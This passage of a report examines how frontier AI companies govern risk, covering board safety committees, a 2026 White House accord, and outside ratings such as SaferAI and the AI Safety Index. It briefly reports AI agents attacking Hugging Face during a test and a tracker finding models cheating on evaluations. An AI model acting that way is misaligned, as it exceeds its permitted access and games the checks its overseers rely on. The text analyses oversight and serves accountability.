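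The survey by Schuett and colleagues can show which ideas experts consider respectable, but not whether a practice reduces risk, because it did not measure outcomes. Schuett and colleagues chose the experts themselves and admit that they probably favored people they knew. They also suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, since it is easier to support "a board risk committee" than a committee with a particular veto. They did not ask the experts to explain their answers. The survey is better evidence of a gap in practice, since none of the companies seemed to have a board risk committee, judging by public information.

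A less prominent result bears more directly on accepting risk. Of the 37 people who answered, 86.5 percent agreed that companies should publish the results of their internal risk assessments and explain why they are willing to accept the remaining risks, unless publication would be dangerous or reveal too much proprietary information.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, shortly after the company disbanded a team working on the control of future, much more capable AI. The first directors on it were Bret Taylor, who chaired the board, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. Altman left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Paul Nakasone, a retired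 general who had led the National Security Agency, also joined. OpenAI announced that executives would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models and that it could, with the full board, delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns.

The committee's powers grew in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, controlled by a nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, negotiated conditions before agreeing not to oppose the change. The committee stayed with the nonprofit. It can require safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. On safety questions, directors of the commercial company must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

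The committee's mandate is unusually strong on paper. It addresses a weakness of capability thresholds, because the committee can act on a danger that no tier describes. It is not publicly known whether the committee has ever used this power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but declined to say whether it had ever done so. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 but did not say who made the decision.

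Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, six days after the company began to release GPT-6 Astra. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" and did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

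Outsiders have little evidence for judging the board risk committee. If the committee asked for changes to a model and got them, the public would see only a slightly later release. A short note after each major launch, recording whether the committee had reviewed the model and required any changes, would make its influence visible and reveal few secrets.

### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic divides oversight between its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some directors, and the number they can choose grows over time to a majority. Anthropic must also give the trust advance notice of some major actions.

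The trust's main power is to choose the people who oversee the executives, so it does not work like a risk committee. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, the trust learned of decisions about models beforehand but had no vote on them. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. If Anthropic followed this rule in February 2026, its directors approved withdrawing the promise to pause.

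Trustees can replace directors they consider careless, which should make the directors listen to them. But replacing a director is a slow way to respond to a dangerous model due for release next week. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included this provision in case the experiment went wrong, and said the required majority would increase as the trust gained power. Zach Stein-Perlman objected in 2024 that without the details, outsiders could not tell how easily investors could override the trustees.

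### The boards above Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Three other leading developers belong to larger businesses, so the directors responsible for their AI also oversee advertising, social networks or rockets. Alphabet's Audit and Compliance Committee oversees major risks at Google and its sister companies, including Google DeepMind. In 2024 Alphabet's shareholders voted down a proposal to add AI to the committee's charter. Schuett and colleagues report that an Institutional Review Committee inside DeepMind oversaw the human rights policy and played a key role in releasing AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It appears to have been a committee of employees, so it had no power over the directors.

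Meta's board has an Audit and Risk Oversight Committee. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs. As of December 2025, none of the three companies' frameworks specified who could overrule a release.

Control of shareholder votes matters as much as how a committee is organized. Alphabet's founders together hold a majority of its shareholder votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta, where he is both chairman and chief executive. US stock exchanges consider directors independent if they are not employees and have no material ties to the company. A director can meet that test and still owe the seat to a controlling shareholder whose plans the committee is supposed to question.

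### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. The text is one page long and voluntary, and its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each signatory agrees to four layers of oversight:

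- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from gaining unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
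- an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

The layers resemble the three lines of defense, with an outside auditor in place of an internal one. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the committee is also responsible for ensuring that the company fixes any problems the reviewers find. This responsibility goes beyond receiving reports but does not explicitly include the power to stop a release. The text does not specify a common auditor or testing method, but the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

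By December, the companies had set dates for some of this work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the White House's account of a 3 December meeting. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that January date to review its compliance with the accord. A committee could satisfy this by meeting once to check whether the company had followed the accord, and would not have to decide whether the remaining risk of any model is acceptable.

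OpenAI has gone further on outside evaluation, although it pledged to do so before the accord. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, introduced Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols provide for a secure on-site workspace, a way to resolve disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. If the assessors can report directly to the Safety and Security Committee, its members will have evidence that has not passed through the executives first.

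The accord has no sanctions for a company that does not comply. Trump created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, nothing the government had released by then gave the group a role in enforcing the accord. Clayton pointed to finance as a model, where regulators had worked with the industry to develop ways to assess risk. But banking regulators can punish a bank whose risk committee does not meet their rules, while the accord's signatories answer only to their own boards and, if they miss a deadline, to public opinion. The text leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law.

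### Whether directors can do the job

Critics of relying on directors can point to their limited time. Schuett and colleagues observe that many directors work part-time and depend on information from the managers they oversee. A committee of five members who each gave it 10 hours a month would work 600 hours a year in total, about a third of a full-time employee's hours, so its members could not check the company's work themselves.

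This is less serious if the committee's job is to decide a few large questions. Companies release major models only every few months, so a committee that meets quarterly and before each release could consider every one. It could also have its own small full-time staff, who would have access to test results and report to the committee's chair instead of the chief executive. Internal use is harder to cover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test that few companies would have thought important enough for a board meeting.

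OpenAI's history supports the complaint about information. Helen Toner, a director in 2022, said in 2024 that the board had not known about ChatGPT's release in advance and had learned of it on Twitter. A committee with the power to delay a release could not have used it in that case. Barring any release until the committee has received the safety reports would help, because executives could no longer avoid a veto by staying silent.

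Expertise is easier to improve, but improving it somewhat reduces independence. Kolter and Christiano understand language models better than most corporate directors could, but many people with that knowledge have worked for the companies or may do so later. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. His public warning suggests that past employment has not made him reluctant to criticize the industry, although a single member can do little if the others disagree. He also has no vote on the board of OpenAI's commercial company, where he is an observer.

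Directors who are independent on paper may still be unable to act against a popular chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The episode may show that no committee can restrain a company whose staff and investors want to go ahead, or only that dismissal was too drastic a tool. Delaying a particular release, for a stated reason and a limited time, would have asked much less of the employees and investors. OpenAI's committee now has the power to delay a release, but it has not yet used it in a public dispute with the chief executive.

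### Beside the military's top official

The military officials who may accept a High risk do not work for the company that built the system, as its directors do, and this difference is clearest when no one acts.

| | Military acquisition executive | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Board committee under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to | The government that buys the system | The nonprofit that controls the company | The company |
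| Main power | Accepts or refuses a High risk | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Oversees controls and ensures that the company fixes problems |
| If it does nothing | Nobody may be exposed to the hazard | The chief executive's approval stands | The company carries on |
| Who answers for the decision | One named official | A group of directors | A group of directors |

A military program needs an official's approval to proceed, whereas OpenAI can proceed with a model unless its committee objects. An overworked committee therefore lets a model through, while an overworked official delays a program. A company could instead require the committee's recorded agreement before any use of a model at its highest risk tier. Recording each director's vote would also make it harder for directors to hide behind a collective decision, as senior British bankers did before the financial crisis.

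Boeing builds aircraft for both airlines and the US Air Force, and its directors are responsible for overseeing safety across the company. However, a government official must sign off on any High risk in a military aircraft, and the directors' approval cannot replace that signature. AI companies have directors but usually no such official, because the public is exposed to their models without being the buyer.

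The closest US equivalent is a voluntary system that Trump ordered in June 2026, under which the government could examine frontier models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Even if an examiner found a serious danger, the company would still decide whether to accept the risk. The law firm sees the accord as a move in the other direction, toward what Trump called self-policing.

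## Independent ratings of company risk management

Several outside groups now publish grades for how AI companies manage risk. These groups cannot stop a release, and most of their evidence comes from the companies, but their scores let customers, investors and lawmakers compare firms that each wrote their own rules. The most detailed ratings come from SaferAI, the nonprofit that proposed pairing risk indicators with control indicators. For the December 2025 ratings, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

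### How SaferAI builds a score

SaferAI derived the criteria from its own proposal for managing frontier AI risk, which borrows from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers known risks, the search for unknown ones, and risk modeling, which traces how a risk could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers the company's risk tolerance and the measurable thresholds that follow from it.
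- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse, protection against loss of control, and checks that these still work.
- Risk governance covers decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, culture and openness.

Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A framework that does not mention the subject gets 0, and one with a structured approach but important gaps gets 50. A statement that the company "may" do something scores lower than a promise that it will. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more then checked everything for consistency. SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them.

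The criterion closest to the military matrix covers whether a company assigns a severity and a probability to each route to harm, publishes the scores and works first on the worst combinations. OpenAI scored 10 percent on it. The score passes through four levels on its way to the total:

1. The criterion is worth 15 percent of the mark for risk modeling methodology, so OpenAI earns 1.5 points out of 100 there. It earns another 7 for describing its method, which makes 8.5.
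2. Methodology is worth 40 percent of risk modeling, so the 8.5 becomes 3.4. Published risk models add 10 points and outside validation adds 5, for 18.4.
3. Risk modeling is worth 40 percent of risk identification, so the 18.4 becomes 7.4. Coverage of known risks adds 25 points and the search for unknown risks adds nothing, for 32.4.
4. Risk identification is worth a quarter of the total, so OpenAI takes 8.1 points from it toward its overall 33.

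OpenAI's 10 percent therefore adds 0.06 points to its total, and a perfect score would have added 0.6. This criterion alone would barely change the ranking of a company that began scoring every risk by severity and probability, as a military program does.

### What the 2025 scores show

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
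| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
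| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |

SaferAI based its criteria on industries with decades of practice and meant them as an aspiration, so low totals are unsurprising. The scores are more informative when compared with the companies' own best work. A company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would score 51 percent, almost three times the median. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the best text came from outside the five leading developers. The median covers only companies that published a framework, which excludes six, including the French developer Mistral, that had promised one at Seoul.

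The results on risk tolerance are among the worst. Meta did best at describing the outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI gave figures for misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But no company stated how probable such an outcome would have to be to be unacceptable. All twelve scored zero for expressing a tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. None scored above 10 percent for attaching a probability to a described scenario, or for setting numerical limits on its safeguards against misuse, such as the largest share of attempts that may get past them.

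Cohere, a Canadian developer, came closest to the military practice in how it treats likelihood. It rates the likelihood and severity of harms on a scale from Low to Very High. It scored highest of the twelve on prioritizing severe and probable risks, but had the lowest total score. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, much as FMEA does, but Stelling and colleagues found no evidence that it applied this formula to particular scenarios.

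No company scored above 10 percent on unknown risks. OpenAI dropped a workstream for finding new categories of risk from the second version of its framework. Military programs, by contrast, must look for hazards throughout a system's life. The median score for protection against loss of control was 6 percent, because the criteria require companies to have already chosen their measures and the frameworks mostly describe research plans.

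Governance had the widest gap between typical and best practice. Most companies described who decides whether to release a model and on what basis, but few described anyone independent who could challenge the decision:

- Only Anthropic had an executive close to a chief risk officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer.
- Only G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, had a dedicated risk committee of managers.
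- Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored well for a board committee that oversees risk.
- Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.
- None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies need to adopt governance structures that banks and nuclear operators already have. Risk analysis may instead need methods that nobody has invented. A regulator could therefore reasonably demand an internal audit department next year, but would get little from demanding a reliable probability of catastrophe.

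### Changes between SaferAI's rounds

SaferAI based its first ratings, published in October 2024, on everything a company had made public, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. For the next round, in July 2025, it counted only the frameworks, because large companies publish more, a research paper may describe an experiment that the company has since dropped, and model reports vary too much to compare. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes the new scale, with 65 criteria each scored from 0 to 100 percent.

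Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024, but the two scores measure different things. A company that did good risk management work but left it out of its framework would have lost marks without changing its conduct.

The July and December 2025 scores are easier to compare, since SaferAI says it keeps its method fixed. Anthropic went from 35 to 34 percent, Meta from 22 to 21 and xAI from 18 to 16, while OpenAI stayed at 33 and Google DeepMind at 20. SaferAI updated its online ratings again in July 2026, after Anthropic had replaced the policy that the paper scored.

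### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on a panel, whereas SaferAI uses fixed weights. The institute is a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's fourth edition, published in summer 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. For the first time, xAI did not reply.

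Seven experts then graded the evidence, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance program at Oxford. Not every reviewer graded every domain. They judged companies against absolute standards rather than against one another, and each decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains, and kept individual grades confidential.

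| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
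| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) grades companies on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies, ranked Anthropic first in every domain and gave OpenAI a C+. In the summer edition that followed, OpenAI scored 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, but it led on risk assessment because it tested for a broader set of dangers and used more outside testers. On 2 December 2026, the summer edition was the newest one listed among the recent projects on the institute's website.

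The reviewers' comments address how companies accept risk more directly than the grades do. They faulted OpenAI for letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group and recommended ending that power. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They found no board power over releases in Meta's framework. One reviewer considered xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no rule connected a crossed threshold to a decision.

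### Whether the ratings agree

Five companies have both a SaferAI score and a grade from the Future of Life Institute's panel for a published safety framework. The two ratings put the companies in the same order, except that SaferAI places Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind and the panel places Google DeepMind ahead. The ratings are only partly independent, which weakens their agreement as evidence. The institute graded the companies separately, but it took its safety framework indicators from SaferAI, which also supplied the underlying evidence.

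The two raters disagree much more about how good the frameworks are. Anthropic's 34 percent from SaferAI sounds like a clear failure, while its B- from the panel is worth 2.7 out of 4.3, or 63 percent. Part of the gap may come from changes in the documents, since the panel graded in June 2026, after Anthropic had withdrawn its unconditional promise to pause. But a weaker promise should have lowered the panel's grade, so most of the gap probably comes from the two groups' different standards. Either rating is reliable for separating the leaders from the stragglers, but the absolute scores are not very informative.

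The ratings from AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, differ more from SaferAI's, with 20 percent for Google DeepMind and 5 percent for Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope. Meta's framework describes its risk modeling and its monitoring of released models more explicitly, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch and the institute also count research and model reports, where Google DeepMind is stronger.

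Small gaps within SaferAI's ranking mean little. Raising a company's internal audit mark by one step, from 50 to 75 percent, adds about 0.6 of a point to its total. The paper gives Microsoft 50 percent for internal audit in the discussion but 75 in the detailed table, and it gives xAI 25 percent for naming risk owners in one place but 75 in another. Changes of that size could close the one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind. The ranking also depends on weighting the four dimensions equally. If governance were left out, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about 33 percent to 29.

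### Documents and conduct

SaferAI scores companies' written promises, which can differ from what the companies do. It would underrate a careful company with a terse framework and overrate a careless one with a well-written framework. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), written by independent experts for governments, also describes companies' implementation of their frameworks as mixed.

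Nor does SaferAI assess whether a promised process would work. A company can earn marks for defining a capability threshold and set it so high that a dangerous model passes below it. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, had proposed criteria that deal with quality. Their rubric has seven, each graded from A to F:

- credibility, or whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it;
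- robustness, or whether it would still do so as risks change;
- feasibility, or whether the commitments are realistic;
- compliance, or whether staff are likely to follow it;
- empowerment, or whether the people who implement it have enough independence and resources;
- transparency;
- external scrutiny.

They suggested that graders could use surveys, Delphi studies or audits, but did not grade any company. SaferAI replies that words like "robustness" leave a company unsure what to do, whereas with 65 narrow criteria it can see exactly what to add. The drawback of such narrow criteria is that credibility, the most important question on the list, is the hardest to break into checklist items. A safety engineer with access to the company's test results could judge credibility, but a reader of the framework usually cannot.

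The index gives conduct more weight. Its section on current harms covers lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, performance on safety tests, and military uses of the models. But the institute cannot verify most company claims and has to assume official reports are true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the index as more useful for judging a vendor's governance than for ranking its products.

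OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face soon after the evidence cut-off, which provides a rough check on the ratings. The reviewers had noted that OpenAI finished outside testing only after some period of broad internal use, and the institute had recommended that it evaluate internal risks first. The attack was not quite the same problem, since the recommendation concerned employees' use of a model and the agents were taking a test. Still, the written criticism was roughly right about where the risk lay, while OpenAI's place at the top of the risk assessment domain would have misled anyone who read only the grade.

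Ratings of models rely on tests rather than company documents. In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan launched a tracker that runs 17 sets of tests on leading models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score in 0.8 percent of cases, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8 percent. Two other Google models best resisted malicious instructions hidden in text. These results describe how a model behaves in tests, but not who at the company would decide what to do if the model behaved badly.

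### How independent the raters are

SaferAI helped write G42's framework and then ranked G42 third of twelve, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The paper discloses its role. The ranking may be accurate, since a framework written with SaferAI's advice would fit SaferAI's criteria. But those criteria come from SaferAI's proposal, so they partly measure agreement with SaferAI.

The Future of Life Institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and none works for a company in the index. The institute is also a campaigning organization. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, that called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. These are two of ten indicators in one of six domains, so they can have changed the totals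 only slightly, but a company could fairly object to losing marks for disagreeing with the institute.

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, is on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and an OpenAI model had the best score on cheating. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed new tests with Nvidia, whose open model did worst on hidden instructions, so the partnership did not obviously lead to a good result.

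More independent raters tend to have less access. Raters who work from public documents don't depend on the companies for access or payment, but they see only what the companies choose to publish. Testers who work inside a company see unreleased models, but the company often pays them. The Future of Life Institute asked companies about such ties in its 2026 survey, and its reviewers concluded that payment by OpenAI and Google DeepMind limited the independence of their outside testers. The reviewers also found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its own safety evaluations.

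### Whether companies change after a low score

SaferAI argues that public scores can improve behavior because companies care about their reputation with recruits and regulators. Google DeepMind and xAI, which scored 20 and 18 percent in SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, revised their frameworks within about two months. Both revisions weakened some of the commitments that SaferAI scores.

xAI's earlier text had committed it to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. The August 2025 version dropped the first commitment and turned the second into something the company "may" do. Google DeepMind's version 3.0, in September, replaced the names of three internal councils with a reference to the "appropriate" governance function. It also let the company weigh its risks against those of competitors. The same version covered more risks than the one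 before, including harmful manipulation, so the change was not all in one direction. Neither company explained the weaker passages.

In February 2026, Anthropic, the top-rated company, withdrew its unconditional promise to pause. Stelling and colleagues credit it with giving extensive public reasons. Under their scoring, the withdrawal would lower its total only slightly, because a policy of halting when safeguards fall short is worth 3.25 points. Anthropic would probably have stayed in the top two even if it had lost all its points on that criterion.

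The evidence that ratings influence companies comes mainly from Meta, which rose from sixth to fourth in the index between December 2025 and July 2026 after publishing a more detailed framework. But the Future of Life Institute also reports that five companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Those deadlines are at least as plausible a cause of Meta's update as its D in the previous edition. A proper test would compare rated companies with similar unrated ones, but there are too few frontier developers for that.

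### Which military elements earn marks

Companies can earn points under the 65 criteria for some parts of the military procedure but not others. The table shows how many points, out of 100, a full mark would add to a company's total.

| Element of the military procedure | Closest SaferAI criterion | Points available | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity categories | Severity and probability for each route to harm | 0.6 | 75% |
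| Probability levels | A probability in the risk tolerance (two criteria) | 4.7 | 10% |
| Fixed matrix | None | 0 | None |
| Authority that rises with risk | None; the nearest is a named owner for each risk | 1.6 | 75% |
| Acceptance before exposure | A protocol for deciding whether to go ahead | 1.6 | 75% |
| Concurrence by the users' representative | None; the nearest is public consultation on the risk tolerance | 0.9 | 10% |
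| Tracking and re-acceptance | A system for tracking risks | 0.8 | 75% |

SaferAI has a criterion called escalation, but it concerns what a company does during an incident, such as a break-in or a misbehaving model. No criterion covers whether more severe risks need approval from more senior people. A company could let a junior manager accept a risk of catastrophe and still earn the marks for a risk owner and a decision protocol, as long as it wrote both down. The index also lacks such a criterion, although its reviewers raised the question of authority in their comments.

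The omission is partly deliberate, because the rank of the person who signs off on a risk matters less under the fixed risk tolerance that SaferAI wants. A program that followed MIL-STD-882E perfectly would lose marks, because the standard neither sets such a limit nor requires an internal auditor.

### Ratings and legal audits

A rater can say that a company's rules are poor but cannot make anyone follow them. Audits required by law have some of the powers that ratings lack. The laws and codes that now apply to frontier developers treat a company's framework as something that others can hold it to:

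- California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what counts as a violation.
- The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to submit their frameworks to the European Union's AI Office.
- Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028.
- California's auditor registry, from 2026, concerns the people who do the auditing.

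An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises by inspecting records that raters don't see. Raters are also necessary because they can criticize the promises themselves, whereas an audit against a company's own framework is only as demanding as the framework. Anthropic's policy before February 2026 called for outside review about once a year, but only of whether staff had followed the procedures, not whether the procedures kept anyone safe.

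SaferAI gives more marks for "we will" than for "we may", but a company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write "may". If the fines prove effective, frameworks could become vaguer, and SaferAI's scores could fall while companies' legal compliance improved. A law that specified minimum content for frameworks would reduce this problem.

Outside assessors under the White House Accord will report to a committee of the company's own directors. *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, judged that the accord's commitments went little further than what the companies had already promised. Private reporting lets an assessor discuss dangerous details, but it gives recruits, customers and legislators no assessments to compare.

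Suppose a company's framework promises not to release a model if more than 1 in 50 skilled attackers can get past its safeguards. A rater who sees only the framework would give the company high marks for stating a number. An auditor then finds that the true share is 1 in 20 and that the company released the model anyway. The rater would have missed this breach, but the auditor can report it, and a state could fine the company. However, neither the rater nor the auditor could have blocked the release, and a $1 million fine is small beside the $300 million that a month's delay cost the company in the earlier example.
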